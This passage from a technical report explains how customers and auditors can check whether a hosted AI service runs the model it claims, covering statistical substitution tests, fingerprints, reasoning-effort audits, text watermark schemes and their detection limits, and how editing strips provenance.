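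Producing a proof is very slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2024 system that took 803 seconds to prove one step of a model with 13 billion weights, and a 2025 system that took 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion. At 803 seconds per token, the bank message would take about 3.7 days. Newer systems may be faster, but the 2024 system would have to be about 40,000 times faster to keep up with a service that generates 50 tokens a second.

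A few days of computing might be acceptable for a single disputed message and a loss of €180,000, but the leading models have far more than 13 billion weights. Guo and colleagues add that existing proof systems work only with whole-number arithmetic, which few services use because it is inefficient on GPUs. A proof made after the event would therefore describe a slightly different calculation from the one that produced the message.

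### How many outputs to check

Nobody has to check every output to catch a provider that cuts costs, because the savings are small unless it cheats often. Suppose a share $f$ of outputs comes from a substitute model and an auditor applies a perfect test to $n$ outputs chosen at random. The chance of missing every substitution is

$$(1-f)^n, \qquad \text{for example} \quad 0.99^{300} \approx 0.049.$$

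If 1% of outputs come from a substitute model and the auditor checks 300, the provider escapes detection about 5% of the time. The auditor needs 29 checks for the same assurance if the provider substitutes 10% of outputs, and about 3,000 if it substitutes 0.1%.

Real tests also miss some of the substituted outputs they check. If a test detects a share $d$ of them, the formula becomes $(1-fd)^n$. Guo and colleagues' test detected at least 40% of answers from a smaller model, but in the worst case only 1.3% of answers computed with 8-bit arithmetic. With 1% of outputs affected, the auditor would need about 750 checks to detect the smaller model and about 23,000 to detect the 8-bit arithmetic.

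False alarms matter just as much. With a false-positive rate of 1%, an audit of 300 outputs from an honest provider would produce about three false accusations. A perfect test would flag about as many outputs from a provider that cheats 1% of the time. Guo and colleagues set their threshold for a false-positive rate below 1 in 100,000. They had only a few thousand requests, too few to measure that rate directly, so they estimated it with a statistical model of rare events.

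The arithmetic also holds only if the provider cannot tell which requests the auditor will check. In Guo and colleagues' design, the auditor poses as an ordinary customer and asks for proof only after the answer arrives. By then the provider has sent a hash of the scores behind that answer. Keeping these records reduces throughput by 1% or less. The proof takes 400 to 900 times as long as the inference, but the provider must produce it only for audited requests. Guo and colleagues describe the system as free of trusted hardware, although in their experiments the proof ran inside an Intel trusted execution environment.

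A random audit estimates how often a provider cheats, so it cannot prove that any particular output came from the claimed model. Even if all 300 checks pass, the bank message could be one of the rare exceptions. A sample of everyone's traffic would also rarely catch a provider that cheated only one small customer. The firm should therefore sample its own requests and have the disputed message rerun while the provider still has that version of the model.

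### Which conditions each method covers

In the table, "yes" means that the method would expose a false entry for that item, provided the necessary records exist.

| Item | Signed weights | Attestation | Exact rerun | Token-DiFR | AFTUNE | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Identifies the files, not what ran | Yes, if the server measures them | Yes | Yes, with enough tokens | Yes, in the blocks checked | Yes |
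| System prompt, input and tool results | No | Only if the server signs their hash | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the first block | Yes |
| Sampling settings and seed | No | Only if the server signs them | Yes | Mostly, but can miss small temperature changes | No | Only if the proof includes the random draw |
| Numerical precision | Only for the stored weights | Yes, if the measured software fixes it | Yes | Large changes quickly, small ones slowly | Only beyond the tolerance | No |
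| Software | No | Yes | Yes, apart from some minor updates | Only if it changes enough tokens | Only beyond the tolerance | No |
| Hardware | No | Yes | Yes, down to the GPU model | No | No | No |

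## Test from outside whether a hosted model is the one named

Hardware attestation needs the provider's cooperation, and a rerun needs the weights. If the purchasing firm has neither, it can still send the service more requests, as any customer can, and study the answers to judge whether the service runs the advertised model, a compressed copy of it, or another model.

The firm can send the same prompt to the service many times and compare how often each reply appears with the frequencies from a source it trusts. A single sampled answer doesn't show these frequencies. For an open-weight model, the trusted source can be a copy on the firm's own machines. For a closed model, it is usually the developer's own service, so the comparison doesn't help if the developer is also the provider under suspicion.

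### The two-sample test

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this comparison into a statistical test. The null hypothesis is that the reference and the service give every possible answer to the chosen prompts equally often. The auditor collects the same number of answers from each and computes a distance between the two sets, called the maximum mean discrepancy. The version that worked best counts matching positions:

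$$d = s_{RR} + s_{AA} - 2s_{RA}$$

Here $s_{RR}$ is the average share of positions at which two reference answers to the same prompt have the same token, $s_{AA}$ is the same average for two answers from the service, and $s_{RA}$ is the average for one answer from each. If these averages are 10%, 13% and 10%, the distance is 0.10 + 0.13 − 2 × 0.10 = 0.03. If both sources ran the same model with the same settings, the three averages would differ only by chance, and the distance would be close to zero.

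The auditor can pool all the answers, split them at random into two new sets and recompute the distance. Repeating the split about a thousand times shows how large a distance chance alone can produce. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a distance at least as large as the original one, the auditor rejects the hypothesis.

Gao and colleagues used 25 short Wikipedia extracts as prompts and drew about 10 continuations of each, up to 50 tokens long. With those 250 continuations, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it detected a typical alteration, such as quantisation or a watermark, about three times in four. It detected every swap between unrelated models but was weaker between related Llama models, with a power of 75% for distinguishing Llama 3.1 8B from the 70B version.

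They then tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses where a company serves a model) for four Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, while those of Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed every one. Liang co-founded Together, and the paper declares this conflict of interest. Each audit cost at most a dollar.

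The distance alone does not show why a hosted model differs from the reference. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was 0.03 away from the reference, about as far as Llama 3 8B is from GPT-3.5 Turbo. But Perplexity's sample answers looked like less varied versions of the reference's, which could be due to a different sampling setting rather than a different model.

### Compressed copies are harder to catch

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried several methods of detecting quantised copies, with little success. They trained text classifiers on 10,000 answers from each version of four open-weight models. The classifiers distinguished the originals from their 8-bit copies with 49% to 52% accuracy, no better than guessing. Benchmark scores also differed little. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a test of general knowledge, and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8%.

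Exact comparison can wrongly flag an honest service, because runs of the same model can produce different outputs. Across 100 prompts, the outputs of commercial services never exactly matched those of Cai and colleagues' own copies of two small models, even though the services always chose the most likely token.

Gao and colleagues' test also did badly here. On the smaller models, its power stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, the rate at which it would flag an honest service. The original results were good, including for 8-bit copies, and both groups used 25 Wikipedia prompts and 50-token answers, so the two sets of results are hard to reconcile. An auditor should check that the test can catch a known compressed copy of the model before treating a pass as reassuring.

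### Asking for a random number

Language models don't pick random numbers evenly, and different models favour different numbers. Asked 30 times for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) uses these biases as a model fingerprint, a statistical pattern in a model's answers that helps to identify it from outside.

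The method uses 40 prompts, made up of ten tasks, such as naming a colour or a city, each in four languages. Bruckner collected answers from 165 models for $34.44. The distance between two fingerprints, averaged over the prompts, runs from 0 (identical answer frequencies) to 1 (no answers in common). The table gives the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the test rejects the right model as often as it accepts a wrong one.

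| Prompts used | Queries, at 15 per prompt | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 23.3% |
| 4 | 60 | 13.2% |
| 8 | 120 | 10.6% |
| 16 | 240 | 9.5% |
| 32 | 480 | 8.4% |
| 40 | 600 | 7.3% |

With 600 queries, a mismatch is about 13 times as likely from a wrong model as from the right one (92.7% against 7.3%). If the firm had put the chance of a substitution at 10% beforehand, a mismatch would raise it to just under 60%, which is a reason to investigate but a poor basis for alleging fraud. Most of the wrong models in this trial were unrelated to the right one, so a cheaper model from the same family would probably be harder to detect.

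The table also assumes that the reference comes from the same deployment. The median distance was 0.14 between two halves of one deployment's answers, 0.23 between two hosts of the same model, and 0.46 between different models. Of 34 pairs of hosts that claimed to serve the same model, ten had distances in the range found between different models.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, get much lower error rates by collecting more answers to fewer questions. They use five prompts that ask a model to choose from a fixed set, such as letters or colours. They store 1,000 reference answers to each prompt, then request 50 answers to each from the service under test, 250 in all. They compare the counts for each prompt with a chi-squared test, then combine the five results using a formula that gives the most weight to the strongest evidence.

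They tested all 240 pairings in which one of 16 models stands in for another, including swaps between Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5. For the four advertised models whose costs they examined, more than 99.5% of decisions were correct at 250 requests. An audit of those models cost between $0.003 and $0.048. None of the pairings involved a compressed copy, so the method may do worse on the substitution that Cai and colleagues found hardest.

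A service may also send only some of its requests to another model, for example when it is busy. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents IRIS, a system for detecting this. IRIS asks the service for random numbers or strings. Before the audit starts, a small trial on known models determines how many queries it will need. When another model supplied 30% of the answers, IRIS detected it 85% of the time on average, with a false-positive rate of 1.7%. Those figures cover only pairs of models that could be told apart in the trial.

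### Measurements since 2024

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 endpoints at three unofficial resellers between September and December 2025, and 11 failed a fingerprint check. On services whose real model was known, the same check wrongly flagged 3% of those serving the model they named and missed 5% of substitutions. Gao and colleagues' test wrongly flagged 4.7% and missed 18.7%.

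Those error rates come from only six test endpoints, and some of the 11 failures look odd. In four of them, the closest match was a larger or newer model than the one advertised, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini, a substitution unlikely to save money. At two resellers, the model sold as "GPT-5" most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, but scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a hard mathematics test. A model as small as GLM-4-9B could hardly score that high. The fingerprint method always returns the nearest entry in its database, so the match is better evidence that the service differed from the official one than that it was running GLM-4-9B.

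The opposite error also occurred. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint check at all three resellers, but it answered about 37% of medical exam questions correctly there, compared with 84% on the official service. The resellers may have run the right model with its reasoning cut short.

Many services let customers pay for more reasoning before an answer. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) tests whether they deliver it. Its method, SWAP, sends the same kind of puzzle twice, once at the paid setting and once at a low one, in random order. If the service treats both requests alike, each answer is equally likely to be better, and the paid setting would win seven times in a row less than 1% of the time. The audit continues until the evidence is strong enough to keep the risk of wrongly passing the service below 5%.

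SWAP needs no outside reference during the audit, so the firm could use it even to check the model's developer. It worked on 20 of 27 models. The exceptions included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, mainly because their low settings also solve hard puzzles. A pass shows only that the service treated the two requests differently, which is less than the paper's title suggests. A service that quietly turned "max" into "high" could still pass.

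The field results so far differ widely:

| Period | What the auditors tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 31 Llama endpoints at nine companies (Gao and colleagues) | 11 differed from the published weights |
| Late 2025 | 24 endpoints at three unofficial resellers (*Real Money, Fake Models*) | 11 failed a fingerprint check |
| 2026 | 34 pairs of hosts of the same model (Bruckner) | 10 pairs differed as much as different models can |
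| 2026 | 15 pairs of hosts of the same model (IRIS) | 14 pairs differed |
| 2026 | 89 audits of reasoning effort at seven relays, which forward requests to other companies' models (SWAP) | 9 gave less than the customer requested, 11 gave more |

These figures do not show a trend, because the studies covered different services and their tests differed in sensitivity. IRIS found differences between nearly all the pairs of hosts it compared and traced them to quantisation and low-level software. A difference found by a test that sensitive does not show that a host has done anything wrong.

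### A method that needs an auditor and the provider

*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes SUMMARK, a system for providers that agree to an audit. It watermarks the short summary of a model's reasoning that some services show beside the answer, and leaves the answer unchanged. Before the service opens, a trusted auditor assigns each model a secret set of words. The auditor also trains a small add-on that makes the model use those words slightly more often in its summaries.

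To check a summary $s$, the auditor counts the secret words in it and computes

$$Z_m(s) = \frac{C_m(s) - \mu_m}{\sigma_m}$$

where $C_m(s)$ is the count for model $m$, and $\mu_m$ and $\sigma_m$ are the mean and standard deviation that the auditor measured beforehand for summaries of that length. A score below the model's threshold means that the summary does not fit the claimed name. The auditor can also compute the score for every enrolled model and pick the highest.

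Zhang and colleagues tested swaps between models of different families and sizes, such as Qwen 1.5B served under the name Llama 3B. They report that they reliably detected these swaps at low false-positive rates, with weaker results after heavy rewriting. They count a quantised copy as the same model and test for compression separately.

For custody, SUMMARK has an advantage over the other tests because it examines the summary of a particular response instead of sampling the service later. If the purchasing firm had saved the summary that came with the bank message, an auditor could check it today. But a genuine summary would not prove that the same model wrote the paragraph about the bank account, because a provider might generate the summary and the answer separately.

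### Why a mismatch does not prove fraud

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes unintended changes to its service, caused by three faults that overlapped in August and early September 2025. One sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a longer context window. Another, a configuration error, produced the stray Thai and Chinese characters that Karvonen and colleagues mention. The third, a compiler bug, could remove the most probable token from consideration. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problems that users were reporting.

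An outside test might have missed them too. The routing fault at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, or about two in an audit of 250. In the worst hour it affected 16%, or about 40 in the same audit. Follow-up requests also tended to return to the same wrong server, so one customer could have had many bad answers while an auditor with another account saw none.

Ordinary changes in settings can also look like a substitution. Miao and colleagues kept the model the same and changed the system prompt, sampling settings or output limit in 26 ways. Minor changes caused their test to flag Claude Sonnet 5.5 in up to 31% of audits. Large changes, such as a long added context or an instruction to prefer the last option, caused it to flag GPT-6 Sol every time. The firm would therefore have to send identical settings to both services, and a hidden instruction at either service could still cause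 a mismatch.

Tests can wrongly reject an updated version of the named model or wrongly accept a different model trained to imitate it. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on only 1,000 examples of computer code, and their test detected the change more than half the time even on Wikipedia prompts. A provider could therefore fail the test after a small safety update. Further training can also make a model's origin harder to recognize. Bruckner found that a Nemotron model that NVIDIA built from Llama 3.3 gave answers closer to those of Qwen models. A distilled model, which learns by imitating another model's answers, might copy the original well enough to pass.

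A provider might also recognise test queries and handle them differently from normal requests. Caching can have a similar effect without any intent to deceive, because a repeated question may get a stored answer. In either case, the result applies only to the test traffic. Miao and colleagues list this among the problems they have not yet solved.

### What dated, repeated tests would add

Apart from SUMMARK, these methods describe a service only at the time of the test. If the purchasing firm tests its provider today and the service passes, the provider may still have run a cheaper model in the week of the bank message and stopped since. If the service fails, the problem may have begun after the message, or the alias may have moved to a new snapshot.

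Regular tests would have narrowed the gap. *Real Money, Fake Models* advises researchers to mix a few test queries into their traffic every day or every few thousand requests, and to keep the raw answers with their metadata. If the firm had tested every Monday and the service had passed on the Mondays before and after the message, a substitution lasting all week would be unlikely. One lasting a few hours would still be possible, so the firm should vary the time of day it tests. It should also send the tests from the agent's own account.

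The reference also needs a date. SWAP repeated identical tests on four dates about two weeks apart, and Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy at low effort ranged from 71% to 87%. If the reference is old, drift like this could be mistaken for a substitution. At Miao and colleagues' highest prices, a fresh reference and an audit every week would cost about $52 a year. If the firm buys directly from the developer, it can use the service's earlier answers as the reference, as Gao and colleagues suggest. The tests would then detect a change but could not show which model was running at the start.

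Frequent testing also produces more false alarms. At a false-positive rate of 5%, an honest provider has a 93% chance of failing at least one of 52 weekly tests ($1 - 0.95^{52}$). A rate of 0.1% cuts that to about 5%, though the firm may need more queries per test to keep the same power. After any failure, the firm should repeat the test immediately with new answers from both services.

The provider could still object that the firm invented the answers. An independent timestamp would rule out only a forgery made after the dispute began, so the firm would also need either the provider to sign receipts or an outside auditor to run the tests.

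## Check a text for a watermark when its records are missing

Suppose the supplier raises the bank message a year later. Nobody signed a receipt, the firm has deleted the agent's transcript, and the provider has withdrawn the model, so nobody can rerun the model or test it from outside. Only the 400 tokens of text remain. If the provider watermarked its output, the word choices contain a statistical pattern that anyone with the provider's secret key can look for without the prompt or the model.

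### Counting green tokens

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proposed a scheme that is easy to follow, though the large services now use others. Before the model picks a token, its software combines the secret key with the previous token and uses the result to split the vocabulary into a green half and a red half. The split looks random to anyone without the key. The software then adds a small bonus to the score of every green token. In the four-token vocabulary used earlier, if the second and fourth tokens are green and the bonus is 1, the chance of picking one of them rises from 22% to 44%.

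A detector with the key repeats the sorting at every position and counts the green tokens. In unmarked text about half the tokens should be green, and the count should vary like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. For $n$ tokens, of which $G$ are green, the distance from the expected count in standard deviations is

$$z = \frac{G - n/2}{\sqrt{n}/2}$$

If 240 of the bank message's 400 tokens are green, $z$ is (240 − 200)/10 = 4.0, a score that unmarked text reaches about 3 times in 100,000. A 100-token message with the same share of green tokens has a $z$ of 2.0, which unmarked text reaches about once in 44 cases.

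A repeated phrase gives the same result every time, so the repeats can't be treated as independent coin tosses. Detectors therefore count each combination of preceding text and chosen token only once.

### Schemes that keep the model's probabilities

The green bonus makes the model use some words more often than it otherwise would. In 2022, while working at OpenAI, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson found a way to avoid this. He recalls in *Anthropic's LLM watermarking* that OpenAI decided against using it, mainly because it feared customers would leave for a competitor without a watermark.

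A model's software needs random numbers to pick tokens anyway. In Aaronson's scheme it computes them from the key and the last few tokens, giving each token $i$ in the vocabulary a number $R_i$ between 0 and 1. If the model gives token $i$ the probability $p_i$, the software picks

$$t = \arg\max_i R_i^{1/p_i}$$

In the four-token vocabulary, the probabilities are about 0.64, 0.20, 0.14 and 0.02. If the key produces the numbers 0.50, 0.90, 0.30 and 0.80, the first token scores 0.34, the second 0.59 and the others almost zero, so the software picks the second. Over many keys, it picks each token exactly as often as the model's probabilities require. Token-DiFR uses an equivalent draw, but its random numbers come from a seed.

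The detector doesn't have the probabilities, but it can recompute $R$ for each token in the text. Winning tokens tend to have high values of $R$. The detector gives each token a score of $-\ln(1-R)$, which is 2.30 for the token above and averages 1 in unmarked text. For 400 unmarked tokens, the total should be about 400, with a standard deviation of 20. A total of 480 or more would occur by chance about 8 times in 100,000.

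With the key fixed, however, the same context always produces the same token, so a user who repeats a prompt gets the same answer. Later schemes restore some randomness, which weakens the watermark.

**SynthID-Text**, from Google DeepMind, chooses each token through a knockout tournament. The software draws several candidates from the model's distribution, and the same token can be drawn more than once. Suppose it draws A, A, B and C. A wins the first match because both candidates are A. B wins the second because the key gives it a higher value than C. The key then gives A and B new values for the final, and the token with the higher value is chosen. The detector either averages the key's values for the tokens in the text or feeds them into a trained scoring model. Google compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers in Gemini and found no significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down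 ratings. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) puts the size of that test at nearly 20 million responses.

**textGrain**, which OpenAI published in October 2026, controls how much randomness the key removes, measured as entropy. A choice between two equally likely words has one bit of entropy, and a forced choice has none. In *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (Fan, 2026), an interview in China Science Daily, first author Xiang Li gives the example of a model that is equally likely to call the weather "warm" or "cold". Half the keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70% and the other half cut it to 30%, so the average across keys stays at 50%. Each key leaves 0.88 of the original 1 bit, so it removes 12% of the entropy. The key in Aaronson's scheme removes all of it.

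Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, describe software that divides the vocabulary into blocks and uses the key to fill a table of random values, with one row per block and several columns. The software moves probability towards the blocks with high values until it reaches a preset entropy budget. It then picks a column and draws a block and a token with fresh randomness. The detector adds up scores much like Aaronson's.

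**Keyrings** is a scheme from the French company Mistral, described in *Keyrings and TextOrca* (2 December 2026). It keeps Aaronson's draw but picks one of several hidden sets of keys at random for each request, so that repeated prompts can get different answers. Its detector, TextOrca, calculates the chance of a false alarm from a formula instead of estimating it from sample texts. Mistral checked the scheme's mathematical guarantees in the proof-checking language Lean.

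### How much text a detector needs

OpenAI tested the textGrain watermark on psychology texts at a target false-positive rate of 1%, according to *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026). *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) compares Meta's scheme of the same name with competing schemes on answers from a small open-weight model, with each scheme set to leave the answers equally varied.

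| Scheme | Tokens | False-positive target | Detected | Detected with speculative decoding | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| textGrain | 200 | 1% | About 80% | – | OpenAI |
| textGrain | 400 | 1% | About 95% | – | OpenAI |
| textGrain | 200 | 0.1% | 89% | 67% | Meta |
| SynthID-Text | 200 | 0.1% | 89% | 50% | Meta |
| TextSeal2 | 200 | 0.1% | 91% | 89% | Meta |
| Keyrings | 256 | 0.1% | 91–95% | – | Mistral |

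Many services speed up generation with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model accepts them or replaces the first one it rejects. The replacement must follow different probabilities from the draft, and many schemes lose the watermark there or split it between keys. Replacement tokens made up about a third of the text in Sander and colleagues' experiments. OpenAI's own method for speculative decoding raised textGrain's rate from 67% to 84%, but produced 5% fewer tokens per round.

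The table is a poor basis for ranking the schemes. Meta and Mistral each found their own scheme ahead, and OpenAI says textGrain matched or beat everything it tested. The two results for textGrain at 200 tokens are also hard to reconcile, since Meta detected more of the texts under a stricter limit on false alarms. The tests used different models, texts and strength settings, each of which can change the result.

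OpenAI's figures imply that at 400 tokens, a detection is 95 times more probable if the text has the mark than if it doesn't (95% against 1%), and a miss is about 20 times less probable (5% against 99%). At 200 tokens, these likelihood ratios fall to 80 and about 5, so a miss is much weaker evidence that the mark is absent from a short text.

### Why facts and code carry little signal

A watermark can affect the text only where the model has a choice. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about Isaac Newton's *Principia*, where the next word has to be "Mathematica". In SynthID-Text, every candidate in the tournament would be the same token, so the key would have no effect. The model also has no choice about the order number, the delivery date and the new account number in the bank message.

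Sander and colleagues prove that if a scheme preserves the model's probabilities, a token can't provide more evidence than the entropy the key removes from it. If each token in a text is a choice between two words with probabilities of 99% and 1%, it has about 0.08 bits of entropy. If the key removes 12% of that, 400 tokens provide at most 3.9 bits of evidence on average, equivalent to a likelihood ratio of about 15. If the two words were equally likely, the limit would be 48 bits, far more than an examiner needs.

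Computer code is often close to the first case. *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* (Tsur, Long and colleagues, 2025) singles out coding as especially hard to watermark. Aaronson is more optimistic, because a programmer can choose names and spacing freely and can write either c=a+b or c=b+a. His point holds for a long program written from scratch, but an agent often changes a few lines in an existing file, where the names and layout are already fixed. A tool call leaves even less choice. When the purchasing agent looks up an order, its output is little more than a function name and an order number.

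Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee show that textGrain becomes undetectable sooner than Aaronson's scheme as the model's token choices become more predictable. In unedited text of $n$ tokens, textGrain becomes undetectable when the model picks something other than its most likely token less than roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the time, while Aaronson's scheme remains detectable down to roughly $1/n$. For 10,000 tokens, these limits are about 1% and 0.01%, though the theorem concerns very long texts and gives only the order of magnitude. textGrain's loss of detectability comes from the fixed number of columns in its table, so a different design could keep an entropy budget without this loss.

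### False alarms depend on the key and the text

A stated false-positive rate may be an average over many possible keys, but a provider uses one key for everyone. Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, give the example of a scheme in which 90% of keys never flag human text and the other 10% flag a tenth of it. The average false-positive rate is 1%, but a provider with one of the bad keys would have a rate of 10%.

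They tested 1,000 keys per scheme on up to 10,000 unmarked passages from each of 12 collections. At a target false-positive rate of 1%, their reconstruction of textGrain's detector stayed near 1% on average, but some keys exceeded 2% on several collections. With the green-list scheme, around one key in ten exceeded 1.5% on ordinary web text. Common phrases cause this. If a key marks the words that usually follow "the" as green, the detector will count too many green tokens in almost everyone's writing.

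SynthID-Text's trained detector did much worse. It has no formula for false positives, so its operator sets the threshold by running it on text known to be unmarked. Dao and colleagues did this with web pages, and the detector then worked well on other web pages. On Python code, all 1,000 keys exceeded the false-positive limit, and the average key flagged over a third of the unmarked samples. At that rate, a detection has a likelihood ratio of at most 3. Thresholds also became less reliable as the gap grew between the year of the sample texts and the year of the test, and the trained detector's threshold worsened fastest.

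Google and Anthropic don't publish the details of their detectors, so their real rates may be better. The detectors could, for instance, use a separate threshold for code. But a disputed email or program can differ from the sample texts as much as these collections differed from each other.

For schemes with a formula, Dao and colleagues recommend a stricter threshold. If the false-positive rate averages 0.0025% over all keys, at most 0.5% of keys can have a rate above 0.5%, because more such keys would raise the average. The chance of drawing one of these keys, plus the chance of a false alarm with any other key, is then at most 1%. On 1,000-token texts, the stricter threshold hardly affected textGrain, which still caught 99.9%, but the simpler SynthID-Text detector fell from 97.8% to 93.4%, and detection drops more on shorter texts. The correction does not work for the trained detector,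 which has no formula.

An examiner can also test the actual key for false alarms. In the purchasing case, someone with access to the detector could run it on old business emails that no model wrote. If 300 emails produced no false alarms, that would support a false-alarm rate below 1% with 95% confidence. Supporting a rate below 0.0025% with the same confidence would take about 120,000 emails with no false alarms.

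### Which text carries a mark, and who can check it

| Provider | Text with a watermark in December 2026 | Who can use the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Output of 19 Claude models in its own products, through its API and on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds | Eligible organisations, such as regulators, police, media, researchers and schools, and some business customers with a legal duty to check their own Claude output |
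| OpenAI | Eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU; API output if the customer turns the mark on | Researchers and expert organisations that OpenAI approves case by case |
| Google | Gemini's consumer products since 2024 | A small group; Aaronson calls access "heavily restricted" |

Claude's coverage is the broadest and applies worldwide. It spans 19 models, including every one launched since 2 August 2026, when the EU's marking duty began, and several older ones. But Anthropic warns that the mark may be unreliable for six of them if the customer changes the temperature or either of two other sampling settings. The six are Opus 3, 4.5 and 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and Haiku 4.5. If the purchasing firm had lowered the temperature of one of these models to make its order messages more uniform, it could have accidentally lost the watermark.

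OpenAI's coverage has a larger gap for agents. A firm that builds its own agent normally uses the model through the API, where the mark is off by default and available only for some models. An examiner could therefore infer almost nothing from an unmarked bank message about whether an OpenAI model wrote it, unless the firm could show that it had turned the mark on. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarks and their detection "early technologies with significant limitations".

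Open-weight models are even harder to cover. Google has released SynthID Text as free software that anyone can add to such a model, but whoever runs the model can leave it out. Dao and colleagues also tested GaussMark, which is harder to switch off because it puts the pattern into the model's weights.

The supplier could not use any of the three detectors because a bearings company is on none of the lists. It would need the police or an approved researcher to run the test. Stellman (2026) also finds, in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, that most people cannot check a text for Claude's watermark. Anthropic plans to widen access over time.

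Even with access, the supplier would rely on a detector run by the provider, which is a party to the dispute. Meta's TextSeal2 partly solves this by using two keys, one of which the provider can publish. Anyone can then run a weaker test with the public key, while the provider keeps the other for the full test. But publishing a key also helps anyone who wants to forge the watermark.

### What a detection leaves open

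If Anthropic's detector found a mark in the bank message, Claude was probably involved at some point. Anthropic states that the mark contains nothing about the user, the organisation or the chat, and that it doesn't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. Light proofreading is unlikely to leave a detectable mark because Claude chooses few of the words, but a translation carries the full mark because Claude chooses all of them. A thief could write the whole message in German, have Claude translate it, and leave the supplier with text that tests positive for Claude's mark.

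The test also produces one result for the whole passage, while the dispute is about one paragraph. Suppose a model wrote 340 of the 400 tokens with a green-list mark, 60% of them green, and a person added a 60-token paragraph about the bank account. The detector should find about 234 green tokens, for a $z$ of 3.4, and report a mark. Testing the bank paragraph alone would not settle who wrote it, because even if the model had written it, about 36 of the 60 tokens would be green, and unmarked text has at least that many about 6% of the time.

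Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers a text detector that identifies the model version. Anthropic's shows only whether Claude was likely involved, and OpenAI's shows only whether it found an OpenAI mark. These detectors therefore can't settle the firm's complaint about a cheaper model from the same family, because text from either model would normally carry the company's mark.

A provider could change this without a new kind of watermark. Aaronson notes that a mark could include which model produced the text and a few more bits of information. The simplest way is to give each version its own key and have the detector try them all, but each added key raises the chance of a false match. With 19 keys and a false-positive rate of 1% for each, an unmarked text would match at least one key 17% of the time. To keep the overall rate at 1%, the detector would need a limit of about 0.05% per key.

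A multi-bit watermark encodes a short message in the text, such as a model number or a date. Five bits are enough to number 19 models. In a simple design, the software would divide the 400 tokens into five groups of 80 and favour green tokens in a group to write a 1 and red tokens to write a 0. If 60% of the tokens in each group had the favoured colour, the detector would misread each bit about 3% of the time and get all five right in about 84% of messages. In the rest, it would read the number of the wrong model or a number that no model has. Error-correcting codes would reduce these errors, but they need extra bits and therefore longer texts.

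Like the model name in a receipt, a version number would be only as trustworthy as the provider that writes it. It would be more useful for catching honest mistakes and for checking text that has lost its metadata.

### Judging style without a key

Style classifiers need no key or cooperation from the provider, so they also work on unmarked text. The best ones are very good at telling whether AI was involved. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared four detectors on human and AI texts. One of them, Pangram, had close to zero false positives and false negatives, and largely kept its accuracy on passages of under 50 words. It was the only one to keep false positives at or below 0.5% without missing much AI text.

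Attribution among models is harder, as Desai and colleagues found with texts from companies other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A judgement based on style also has no guaranteed false-positive rate, because the rate can only be measured on texts whose authors are known. Dao and colleagues treat this as a reason not to rely on style in serious accusations. But their own results weaken the contrast with watermark detection, because SynthID-Text's trained detector depends on sample texts in the same way.

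The two methods can still complement each other. Kimi K3 writes so much like Claude that a style classifier would probably confuse them, but Kimi K3 doesn't have Anthropic's watermark key. If the bank message read like Claude and also carried Claude's mark, Kimi K3 would be an unlikely source, though still a possible one, because a model trained on a lot of watermarked text can pick up a faint trace of the mark.

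## Measure what stripping, editing and paraphrase leave behind

The watermark detection rates given so far are for unchanged model output, but disputed texts have usually been altered. By the time the supplier complains, the bank message may exist only as a passage in a forwarded email, and the PDF letter only as a screenshot on a clerk's phone.

### Ordinary handling removes credentials

A content credential normally sits inside a file, so any step that makes a new file can leave it behind, even when nobody is trying to hide anything. If the clerk copies the letter's wording into an email, the words arrive without the manifest. A screenshot is a new picture of the letter, and converting the PDF to another format may drop the manifest. OpenAI warns that uploads, downloads and resizing can also remove or break an image's credential.

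In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded a video made with OpenAI's Sora to eight large social platforms. The video carried a content credential. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, in a notice in the video's description. A missing label can mean that the platform deleted the credential, or that it kept the credential but didn't show a label. In the second case, an investigator who downloaded the file could still read the credential.

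A survival percentage would mean little for metadata, because a route usually treats all files of the same type alike. The purchasing firm can test its own route by sending a signed letter through its email system and checking the copy that arrives. OpenAI's public checker reports no conclusion about an image's origin when it finds neither a credential nor a watermark.

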